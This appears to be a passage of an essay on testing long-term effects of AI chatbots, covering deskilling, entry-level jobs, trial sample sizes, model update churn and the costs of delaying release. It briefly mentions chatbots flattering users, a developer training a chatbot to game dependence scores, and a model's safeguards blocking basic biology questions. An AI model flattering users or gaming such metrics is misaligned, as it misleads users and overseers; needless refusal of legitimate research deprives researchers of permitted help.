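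The doctors may have come to rely on the software to direct their attention. But the study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so other changes between the two periods could also explain the fall. For example, the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

The paper's results also need caution because doctors using the AI found growths in 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than they had found before it was introduced. In randomized trials, such software has usually raised detection. Either the doctors' skills had declined so far that the AI could not make up for it, or the patients or the workload had changed. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by introducing AI at some centres later than others and regularly testing doctors at all of them without it.

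Newcomers, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Developers who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who had it do the work. The experiment was small and covered a single session. It cannot show whether the developers would have caught up later, or whether they would need the knowledge if AI remained available.

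### Jobs

Chatbots answer routine questions, so call centres are an obvious place to look for job losses. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

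The timing fits AI, but companies have also been moving customers to websites and apps. Moving call centres abroad could explain losses in rich countries, though it would not by itself reduce the worldwide total. The pattern is not universal either. In the Philippines, contact centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, by their industry association's count, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*

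In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, a large payroll company, to compare employment across US occupations by how much of the work AI could do. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to the least exposed. They revised the figure to 16% in November 2025. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline.

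Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for this by comparing workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that affects all of a firm's staff equally. This does not rule out the possibility that firms cut junior programmers in particular because they had hired too many. But the fall in employment was concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to automate tasks than to assist with them, which is harder to explain by interest rates.

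The 16% is also a relative figure. If a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer becomes a care worker instead, employment falls in an exposed occupation and rises in an unexposed one, so the gap between them grows by more than the number of jobs lost.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Earnings and hours did not change for workers who used chatbots relative to those who did not. A later revision ruled out average effects larger than 2% after two years.

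The Danish and American findings can both be right. A firm can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay, so a study of people who already have jobs could miss the change. If AI lowered demand both for workers who use it and for those who don't, comparing the two groups would miss that too. Denmark's labour market also differs from America's, and the Danish surveys covered the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which could do far less than current AI agents. The evidence makes some loss of entry-level work in the United States fairly likely, but gives little support to the idea that AI had reduced overall employment by 2025.

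### What a trial before release could have caught

The harm at the Turkish high school appeared within four practice sessions, each followed by an exam. Any company planning to sell a chatbot to schools could have run that experiment first, as long as it tested students without the chatbot afterwards. Maryland ran a trial before releasing its assistant. The result was unclear, but the university learned that hardly anyone used the assistant.

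A trial could also have tested the colonoscopy finding, since the reported decline took only three months. Hospitals would have had to do some examinations without AI and measure how well the doctors performed in them. It would take years to learn whether doctors who train with AI from the start ever become as good at working without it as doctors who trained without it, but a few hospitals could find out before the rest adopted AI.

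No trial of individual users could have revealed AI's effect on entry-level jobs. Employers decide how many beginners to hire after seeing what AI does for their existing staff, and a beginner's prospects depend on what all employers do. Such a trial would also miss changes to exams, which universities redesign only once enough students have AI. These effects appear only once many people use a product, but releasing it in some places before others would at least provide a temporary comparison group. School districts that ban AI might provide one too, though their students can still use it at home.

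## How long and how large a test would have to be

A test of long-term effects needs enough time for an effect to develop and enough people to tell it apart from chance. Most chatbot trials so far have lasted a few weeks and included a few hundred or a few thousand people. Whether that is enough depends on how large the effect is and how many users it affects. The number of people needed in each case can be found with a short calculation.

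### Trials, field studies and simulated users

Mitchell and colleagues compare randomized trials, field studies and simulated users as ways to gather long-term evidence. A randomized trial is the best of these at establishing cause, but the longer it runs, the more people leave. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*, a review of 41 trials, estimates that about 16% of chatbot users dropped out of trials lasting up to four weeks, 25% at 9 to 12 weeks and 30% in longer ones. The last figure is rough because only four trials ran that long. Most of these chatbots also followed fixed scripts, and people might stay longer with a modern one.

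People who leave a trial often differ from those who stay. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, a trial with 285 participants, more people left the chatbot group than the comparison group, and those who left had started out more depressed and anxious. This kind of dropout can hide harm. Suppose a chatbot makes 10 of every 100 users worse by 10 points on a depression scale and has no effect on the other 90. The average user is 1 point worse off, but if eight of the ten harmed users leave before the final survey, the average among the remaining 92 is only about 0.2 points worse. Recruiting extra people at the start keeps the final sample large but doesn't correct this bias. Researchers have to persuade people to answer the last survey even if they stopped using the chatbot months earlier.

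Field studies follow people who use AI as they normally would, through surveys, chats that users donate or a company's records. They can cover millions of people for years, but they are prone to confounding, in which another factor influences both who uses the product and how they fare. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, give an example from medicine. Doctors are more likely to prescribe antidepressants to people with severe depression, so suicidal thoughts may seem to come from the drug when the illness caused them. The same problem arises when lonely people turn to chatbots, and a larger sample doesn't remove it. Most average effects of chatbots on health have been small, and Hammad and colleagues add that small effects are the ones unmeasured differences between people can most easily explain. Outside researchers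 also struggle to get the data, since companies hold most of it.

A test can use simulated users, where one AI model plays the person and talks to the model under test, so a month of conversations may take hours. But the simulated person is slightly unrealistic from the start and drifts further from real behaviour over the weeks. In the customer-service conversations studied in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 49% of messages from a simulator built on GPT-4o were polite, compared with 15% of those from real people. Some simulators also volunteered more specific information than real people did. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports a smaller gap in politeness, 39% against 20%, and found that telling the simulated users to be less polite reduced some of the mismatch. A chatbot that copes well with polite, forthcoming users may do worse with someone who is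 angry or hides what is wrong.

Simulation also cannot estimate how common a harm is. Shen and colleagues designed their simulated children to probe for particular risks, not to represent the population. Running 30,000 of them would cost little, but it would not show what proportion of real children come to harm.

### Detecting a small average effect

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot changes depression scores by 0.1 standard deviations on average. A change that small can matter in a large population. If scores follow a bell curve and 100 in 1,000 people score above a cut-off, raising everyone's score by that amount would put about 119 above it.

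For a trial with two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the usual standard of proof, under which chance alone would produce a "significant" difference in only 5% of trials. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. For an effect of 0.1, the answer is about 1,570 people per group. If 30% drop out, the researchers must start with 1,570 ÷ 0.7, or about 2,240.

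Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, an effect twice as large needs only a quarter as many people, about 390 per group. The formula can also be used to work out which effects a small trial could miss. The Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano ended with 155 people, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.45 standard deviations, but not one of 0.1.

If researchers adjust for each person's score on the first day, and first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7, they need only about half as many people. A stricter standard of proof requires more people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a 0.5% threshold for new claims about cause, which would raise the number needed from 1,570 to about 2,660.

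The same guidelines warn that people in the comparison group may use AI anyway. If 80% of one group and 30% of the other use a chatbot, the average difference between the groups is only half the effect on a user, so the trial needs four times as many people, or about 6,280 per group. Low uptake makes the problem worse. If only 15% took up the offer, as in the Maryland trial, detecting an effect of 0.1 on those who used the tool would take about 70,000 students per group.

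### Detecting a rare harm

An average can stay level while a few people are seriously harmed. If none of n users has a particular crisis, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that this "rule of three" gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. For example, if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, each user has a 0.9999 chance of avoiding the crisis, and the chance that 30,000 users all avoid it is 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%. So a test would need about 30,000 users without a single case to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

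At that rate, a popular product could harm many people. OpenAI reported in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that 1 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and 1 in 10,000 of them is 100,000 people. A chatbot that widely used could harm nearly 100,000 people even if a test on 30,000 users had found no harm.

The rule of three is hard to use in practice because most crises also happen to people who don't use the product. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients because finding no liver problems among that many would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases even if the drug caused none, so they added comparison groups. Studies of psychosis or suicide among chatbot users would also need comparison groups.

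Comparing groups requires many people when events are rare. Suppose a crisis normally strikes 1 person in 10,000 a year and a chatbot doubles that to 2. With 30,000 people in each group, researchers would expect three cases in one and six in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance. They would need about 235,000 people per group, with roughly 24 and 47 cases, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. An increase of the same absolute size is harder to detect when the illness is more common. First episodes of psychosis affect around 2.5 people in 10,000 a year, and detecting one additional case per 10,000 would take about 470,000 people per group.

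A test can sometimes be shorter if it includes more people. If the risk is the same every month, following 360,000 people for one month gives about as much information as following 30,000 for a year. But if the risk builds up with use, the shorter study misses it however many people take part, because none of them has reached the twelfth month.

### Randomizing whole schools or towns

When AI affects people who don't use it, researchers have to assign whole schools or towns instead of individuals. But pupils at the same school resemble one another, since they share teachers and a neighbourhood, so each additional pupil from that school adds less information than a pupil from another school would.

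To allow for this, statisticians multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of pupils measured in each school and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between schools. With 100 pupils per school and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95. The 1,570 pupils per group therefore become about 9,340, which requires 94 schools with the chatbot and 94 without.

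Measuring more pupils in each school barely helps. Even with unlimited pupils, this example would need 79 schools per group. The same limit applies to Maryland's thirty instructors, however many students they teach. Testing whole towns is harder still, because a study needs dozens of them and residents can download the same app wherever they live. Adjusting for earlier scores reduces the number of schools or towns needed, often by a lot when the outcome is a school test.

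### How many versions a year-long trial outlasts

Suppose a 12-month trial of ChatGPT had begun on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and its announcements of *GPT‑5.1* (2025) and *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). "Instant" models answer everyday questions quickly, while "Thinking" models spend longer reasoning.

| Time since the start | Date | Change in ChatGPT |
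|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 released |
| 3 months | 12 November | GPT-5.1 released |
| 4 months | 11 December | GPT-5.2 released |
| 6 months | 13 February 2026 | GPT-5 withdrawn |
| 7 months | 3–11 March | GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking released; GPT-5.1 withdrawn |
| 9 months | 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant becomes the default |
| 11 months | 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol released to paying users |
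| 12 months | 6 August | GPT-5.6 Luna announced as the new default for free users |

OpenAI would have released six numbered successors to GPT-5 before the trial ended. It would have removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT halfway through the trial, and released and removed GPT-5.1 within four months. The researchers would have had less than a month to analyse their results before the release of GPT-6 Astra, which Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

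OpenAI also changed the models between releases, often in ways that matter to a study of health. In October 2025 it updated GPT-5 Instant to recognize distress better. In January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational, and less than three weeks later it made the same model's replies more measured. In March it reduced GPT-5.3 Instant's use of teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which might encourage people to keep chatting. OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.1 Instant as "warmer", and Kirk and colleagues varied much the same quality in their British trial.

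Researchers can avoid this by keeping one version fixed throughout. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5 from ChatGPT, it left the model available to software developers, so a research team could have built its own app and used GPT-5 all year. The results would be easier to interpret, but they would be about a chatbot the public could no longer use in ChatGPT. If the team let participants use ChatGPT as it changed, it would be studying the real product, but it might not be able to tell whether a rise in loneliness in the seventh month came from seven months of use or from that month's new model.

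One solution is to recruit a new batch of participants every month or two, each with its own comparison group. In the seventh month, newcomers and people who joined at the start would be talking to the same version of the AI. If only the first batch had become lonelier than its comparison group, length of use would be the more likely cause.

### When a finding applies to the next version

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats a single study as evidence about one configuration of model, users and task. Applied strictly, that rule would make most year-long trials out of date by the time anyone read them. But a model's effects on its users can outlast an update. Someone who has spent a year asking a chatbot instead of a friend for advice still has that habit after the update.

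How well a finding applies to later versions of a model depends on what caused the effect. If people ask ChatGPT what they would otherwise ask a friend, as some did in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, any version that answers well could replace those conversations, and a better one might replace more of them. The effects of flattery depend on how much a particular version flatters, so one update could remove them and a later one could bring them back.

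Year-long trials will stay useful for longer if they vary a feature, such as warmth or readiness to give answers, instead of comparing named models. A developer can measure that feature in each new version within days, then run a trial of a few weeks to check whether the new version's early effects match the old version's. If they differ, the developer can no longer safely rely on the year-long result.

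This method works poorly for abilities that earlier versions lacked. In June 2026 OpenAI began giving free users improved personalization, with replies that draw on some of their past chats. Users could become more attached to a chatbot that remembers last month's argument with their sister than to one that doesn't, and a trial of a model without that memory could not measure the difference.

### Early indicators

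Researchers who cannot wait for a final outcome may measure something that changes sooner, such as dependence on a chatbot after four weeks instead of depression after two years. This works only if products that change the early indicator also change the outcome, and a correlation between the two is not enough to show that. For example, dependent users may well be lonelier, but if loneliness caused the dependence, a redesign that reduced dependence would leave them just as lonely.

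An indicator can be falsely reassuring, as at the Turkish high school, where practice scores rose while students learned less. It can also raise a false alarm. In the British trial, the friendlier chatbots increased attachment within a month without affecting average emotional health. A regulator who banned them because of this might have prevented later harm, or might have taken away something people enjoyed without benefiting anyone.

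Indicators become less reliable once a company has to meet a target for them. A developer that must keep dependence scores low could train its chatbot to praise human friendship. Users might then describe themselves as less dependent without seeing their friends more often. Measures close to the outcome, such as an exam taken without AI or a doctor's detection rate with the software switched off, are harder to manipulate.

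To find out whether an early indicator predicts long-term results, researchers would have to follow people using, say, ten different chatbots for a year or more, and check whether the products with the worst scores at four weeks also had the worst results at the end. Trials of loneliness and attachment have been too short for that. For now, a bad early result is a good reason to investigate a product, but favorable early results are weak evidence that it is safe to use for years.

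### Whether such a study is possible

No developer could find every effect on every kind of user before launch, and a rule that required this would amount to a ban. But the effects people worry about don't all need the same study.

Many of the harms appear within weeks. Growing attachment, the effects of flattery, less time spent with other people and poorer learning all showed up in trials lasting a month or less. A company could test for these before release with 400 to 2,240 people per group, depending on the size of effect it wanted to detect. Academic researchers have already run a trial on roughly this scale in Britain.

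Detecting rare crises requires far more people, so a company could look for them only once a product was in use. Two groups of 235,000 would make up less than 1 in 2,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, and OpenAI could form them by randomly delaying a new feature for some people. Such a test would measure the effect of the feature, not of ChatGPT as a whole. Researchers would also need better data than chat logs, because a user admitted to hospital may stop writing. With users' consent, they could link the groups to medical records.

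Researchers will need years to measure how AI affects the way teenagers learn to form friendships, or whether trainee doctors ever become good at working without it. They won't necessarily need huge numbers of participants. A three-year study could detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations if it began with about 780 people per group, even if half dropped out. To avoid assigning any child an AI companion, researchers could recruit teenagers who already use one and randomly offer half of them help in cutting down. If few accepted, the study would have to be larger. Researchers could start it now, without waiting for the next model.

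## When waiting for evidence is worth its cost

A developer that runs a year-long trial before releasing a product makes everyone who would have benefited from it wait a year. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on whether wide use is hard to undo and whether the harm avoided exceeds the benefit postponed. Of the premises in the case for slowing down, these two are the hardest to test because they depend on the size of a harm that nobody has yet found.

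### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is cheap to change, but people don't yet know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know, so many people and organizations rely on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

The second half of this dilemma fits some effects of AI better than others. OpenAI can make ChatGPT less flattering with an update. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, regular users became slightly less lonely after two weeks without AI assistants, so at least some of the effect of ordinary use seems to wear off. But a suicide cannot be undone, and a company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies.

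Collingridge recommended making choices that are easy to correct, rather than waiting until society can foresee everything. For example, a school that keeps its supervised exams while it tries out an AI tutor can drop the tutor more easily than one that has redesigned every course around it.

### Precaution and the value of keeping options open

The usual policy response to such uncertainty is the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, contains a weak version. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A regulator may therefore act before anyone has proved harm, but must still consider the cost. The stronger Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners issued in 1998, puts the burden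 of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity, much as the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter did for AI developers.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle, applied consistently, forbids every option, because delay also harms people. For example, releasing a therapy chatbot may harm some patients, but withholding it leaves others depressed, so a rule against taking any unproven risk would forbid both.

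Economists have a more precise reason for waiting, which they call option value. A company that delays a product can still release it next year, but it cannot undo harm caused by releasing it now. Waiting therefore has extra value when an action is hard to reverse and useful information will arrive in the meantime.

A pause may also be hard to reverse. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on sustained investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably become a long slump. This argument is much weaker against delaying one product than against halting all development.

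### A simple decision rule

Suppose a company must release a product now or test it for a year first. Waiting is better if

p × q × L > (1 − p) × b

where p is the chance that the product is seriously harmful, q is the chance that the test would find the harm, L is the loss that could not be undone and b is the benefit that a year's delay would cost. The left side is what waiting can be expected to save. It counts only cases where the product is harmful and the test detects it. The right side is the expected cost of holding back a product that turns out to be safe.

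Suppose p = 0.1, q = 0.6, L = 200 and b = 10, with loss and benefit both measured in, say, thousands of years of healthy life. Waiting prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.6 × 200 = 12 and gives up an expected benefit of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the company should wait. But if half the harm can be reversed, L falls to 100 and waiting prevents an expected loss of only 6. The company should then not wait, because it would still give up an expected benefit of 9.

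The numbers are invented, but they help show where people disagree. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of serious harm is above about 8% when L is 200, or above about 14% when L is 100. Two people who disagree only about whether users recover can therefore reach opposite conclusions. The quality of the test matters as much. In the first example, a test with less than a 45% chance of finding the harm would not justify a year's wait.

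The example also shows why a product can be worth releasing and still worth delaying. Suppose a safe version would bring a total benefit of 100 over its lifetime if released now. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200, or 70. Waiting reduces the benefit of a safe product to 90, but a harmful one is released only if the test misses it, so the expected value is 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 200, or 73.

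### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the test never flags a safe product as harmful. If it flagged one safe product in 20, and the company abandoned those products, the expected value of waiting would fall from 73 to about 69, and immediate release would again have the higher expected value. A test with many false alarms can therefore do more harm than no test, especially when the product has large benefits.

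Under the same rule, the company should stop testing after one year if a second year would raise the chance of finding the harm from 0.6 to 0.7. The extra year would save another 2 but lose up to 9 more. Long studies usually find the most obvious effects first, while patients and other users lose roughly as much in the second year of waiting as in the first.

The rule leaves out several considerations, some of which weaken the case for waiting. If a rival sells a similar product in the meantime, users may suffer the harm anyway, so the company's delay would prevent little of it. A company that can release to a small group doesn't have to choose between everyone and nobody, though whether that helps depends on how the release is designed. The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them, and it treats all evidence as coming from tests before release.

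### Learning by using the product

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions that last assumption. In his model, regulators don't know at first whether AI is harmful, and they choose how widely people use it in each of two periods. If it is harmful, wider use in the first period makes them more likely to find out before the second. Use at 30% of the maximum gives a 30% chance of discovery, and full use makes discovery certain.

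Full use of AI in one period brings a benefit g. There is a chance μ that AI is harmful, in which case it causes damage d. Regulators give the second period a weight δ. Because d is greater than g, they would never knowingly allow harmful AI. If they could learn nothing, they would allow full use only when g was greater than μ × d.

Now suppose that they can withdraw AI if it proves harmful. Full use brings g − μd in the first period. With probability 1 − μ no harm appears, and use continues for a second benefit, worth δg today. The total is positive when

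μ < (1 + δ)g ÷ (d + δg)

(The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its formula for the total gives a plus.) With g = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, regulators who cannot learn should refuse AI if the chance of harm is above 25%, while regulators who learn from use should allow it up to 39%. Between 25% and 39%, regulators who learn accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is harmful.

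If use can never fall below its first-period level, the same numbers lead to different advice. At a 20% chance of harm, regulators who would otherwise have allowed full use should start at about 69%. At a 27% chance, regulators who would otherwise have allowed no use should still allow about 45%, because good news could justify expanding it later.

Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers discover harm at a fixed rate whether or not the public uses AI. The table shows how each kind of learning affects first-period use, relative to a world where regulators learn nothing.

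| Source of knowledge | If use is reversible | If use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world use | Faster | Slower if regulators would otherwise have approved; faster, or no change, if they would have refused |
| Laboratory study | No change | Slower if regulators would otherwise have approved; no change if they would have refused |

Real-world use can reveal social effects that a study of separate users cannot detect. In Gans's example, generative AI in schools might make assessment harder and demotivate students at first, but later give them new, personalized ways to learn. A short test before release could find the early harm and block a product that would have been useful. It could just as easily miss the loss of entry-level jobs.

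The model assumes, however, that harm from full use becomes visible within one period. If an effect takes five years to appear, a period must last at least five years, and users suffer the damage throughout. The model also assumes that doubling the number of users doubles the chance of discovering harm. For most effects of chatbots, additional users stop adding much knowledge long before full use. Two groups of 235,000 people are enough to detect a doubling in the rate of a rare crisis, and adding hundreds of millions of users without a comparison group would expose far more people to teach researchers very little. The argument for learning by use therefore strongly supports letting some people use a product under study, but only weakly supports releasing it to everyone at once.

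### Learning as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion because they assume that society learns about risks over time, regardless of how many people use the technology. In their model, a new technology raises productivity growth in each sector of the economy that adopts it, but people may misuse it in ways that cause large damage, and some sectors may then be unable to go back to the old technology.

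The best adoption path in this model is gradual and usually convex, meaning that adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. Each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer, so the case for holding back weakens. If damages are large and rise in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress should lead to slower adoption. Faster progress brings larger benefits, but it also makes getting stuck with a harmful technology worse, which increases the value of learning whether it is harmful before adopting it widely. Acemoglu and Lensman justify linking damage to productivity by noting that many experts fear catastrophe or misuse, both of which would do more damage as systems became more capable.

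The link between capability and harm is much less convincing for the slow effects of chatbots. A more capable tutor might teach better and leave students less dependent, or it might do all their homework. Because loneliness and harm to learning don't necessarily increase with capability, this result supports slowing frontier development more strongly than it supports delaying a study app.

In the model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all of the social damage. Acemoglu and Lensman cite, for example, disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for the platforms. According to Quartz, they tentatively favoured a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors. A single rule for every sector would be either too strict where mistakes are easy to correct or too lax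 where they are not.

Unlike Gans's model, which is too favourable to mass release, this model is too favourable to waiting, at least for consumer chatbots, because researchers learn nothing about them from delay alone.

### Making developers pay for harm

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, examines a third possibility, in which developers can run "beta tests" that reveal information about harm to outsiders. According to Gans, these tests don't require actual adoption, and developers can keep their cost down by keeping the scale close to zero. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore focus less on how fast to release than on who has a reason to test and to act on the result.

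One paper found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing is enough by itself. A developer may carry out the required test and still choose a product that is too risky for everyone else. Making developers liable for harm gives them a reason to prevent it, but a company can lose no more than it owns. Even with that limit, combining liability with compulsory testing comes close to the best outcome when tests are cheap.

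Under the decision rule, this limit can change whether a company waits. In the first example, society loses 200 if the product is harmful, so waiting saves an expected 12 and costs 9. A start-up that would go bankrupt after paying 50 expects to save only 0.1 × 0.6 × 50, or 3, by waiting. If waiting costs it 9, it releases at once, even though society would be better off if it waited.

Liability can also discourage useful products. Gans cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. For slow effects, a court would have to establish years later that a chatbot caused someone's isolation or that a tutor left a student unable to do algebra. If that is hard to prove, companies have little to fear from liability, and the combined policy becomes much less effective.

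### Patients who would have benefited

The most serious objection to slowing down is that people will die waiting for cures that faster AI development might have produced in time. Supporters of faster AI call these deaths an "invisible graveyard". Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, as the hosts of a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, point out. If AI could prevent 95% of cancer deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about 9.5 million more deaths. Even a 10% chance of causing such a delay would mean 950,000 more expected deaths, a far greater harm than any that researchers have traced to chatbots.

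In *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues in detail that such gains are possible. He imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, which could run laboratory robots and direct human researchers. He estimates that major discoveries, such as new ways to edit genes or observe cells, come about once a year and together drive more than half of progress in biology. Small numbers of talented people make most of these discoveries, often years after they first became possible. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a gene-editing tool.

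He concludes that such an AI could make discoveries at least ten times as fast, and compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He doubts that it could fit a century of progress into one year, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments must follow others. In that essay, the 5 to 10 years begin only once the AI exists. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

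Yet the same essay calls for slower AI development. Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers use the time to make them safer. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of that time. So someone who expects enormous medical benefits can still favour delay if the danger is large and the time is useful. However, his reasons concern loss of control and misuse, not gradual effects on users.

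### Emma Pierson's reply and her critics

Emma Pierson is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Amodei was once her mentor. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026, she writes that she hopes superhuman AI will be delayed, even though she has more to gain from a cancer cure than most critics of AI. She carries a mutation that gives her a high risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and surgeons recently removed her ovaries.

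She mainly argues that a lack of intelligence is only one obstacle to curing cancer. AI has advanced fastest in fields such as chess, mathematics and programming, where it can produce unlimited data, experiment freely and measure the results exactly. Data on cancer are finite. They come from laboratory experiments and clinical trials, which have to wait for living tissue to respond, and experimenting freely on patients would be unethical. Transformer, a publication about AI, makes a similar point about AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Structural biologists had already produced the data AlphaFold needed, but there is no equivalent store of cancer data.

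Pierson also thinks researchers have not yet taken full advantage of the AI they already have. That makes slower development less likely to delay cures, because scientists could keep using existing models to design drugs and analyse scans during a pause in training. Limits on deployment can also slow research. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, it temporarily blocked most basic biology questions for fear of bioweapons, which made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker predecessors.

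The length of clinical trials supports part of her argument. OpenAI puts the average trial at nearly 7.5 years. If a drug takes three years to discover and 7.5 to test, making discovery ten times as fast shortens the whole process from 10.5 years to 7.8, a reduction of about a quarter. At today's average pace, a treatment would have to enter trials by early 2029 to be ready within ten years of Amodei's September essay.

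Amodei anticipated this objection in 2024. He argued that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a large study. The average cancer drug, for example, extends life by a few months. Trials of a treatment with a large effect need fewer patients, and regulators can approve it faster, as they did with COVID vaccines, which took nine months. He also expects AI to develop better laboratory models of disease, so that fewer drugs fail in human trials.

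That last point may be the best answer to Pierson. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* separates a trial's speed from its chance of success, which is only about 10% for a drug that enters human testing. If AI raised that to 50%, the same number of trials would produce five times as many treatments, even if no trial ran faster. But according to the article, AI needs rich data from early human studies before it can design much better drugs. One reader objected on Asimov Press that the slowness of today's trials has little relevance to a scenario with a century of progress in a decade, since much more powerful AI could change how research is done.

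Laboratory evidence so far fits a narrower hope, that AI can speed up some steps of research. 金融界's *Vertex执行董事长称AI在5至10年内治愈大多数人类疾病是胡说，尚无完全由AI设计药物获批上市* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says that Anthropic's Claude helped researchers cut a protein purification from about three days to 90 minutes. But according to its headline, no drug designed entirely by AI has reached the market. Ramesh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* that most of Anthropic's own drug research has not reached human testing.

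Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, told The Wall Street Journal that his company had tested about 50 AI firms on a database of 10,000 compounds, and none had independently produced a working drug. The result is discouraging, but it would mean less if the database contained no good drug or if the firms used much weaker methods than today's.

AI will probably speed up medicine, but it is much less certain that delaying frontier development by a year would delay cures by a whole year. If clinical trials are the bottleneck, the delay to cures could be shorter, because promising drugs would still be waiting for trials when development resumed. If AI is about to transform the research process itself, cures could arrive nearly a full year later. The risk that people would die waiting for cures is a serious reason to avoid long, general pauses, even though nobody has good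 enough evidence to estimate the delay reliably or give a precise death toll.

Delaying most of the products whose slow effects worry people would have little direct effect on medical research. Keeping a companion chatbot from teenagers for a year would not deprive anyone of a microscope or a cancer trial. Strict rules on all consumer products could slow medical research indirectly, because those products help pay for frontier models, but that connection is much weaker. Medical chatbots are different because the patients who use them may have no alternative. A researcher interviewed for Harvard's graduate school of arts and sciences described a choice between problems of commission and omission: approving tools on poor evidence could harm many people, while delaying them leaves patients who cannot see a doctor with nothing.

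### Who bears the cost of delay and of harm

Cancer patients largely bear both the risk of taking an untested drug and the risk of waiting for tests. Someone with a few months to live may reasonably accept an untested treatment, because waiting is more dangerous for them than side effects. An adult who wants to try a companion chatbot can also weigh the risks, at least if somebody has told them what is known.

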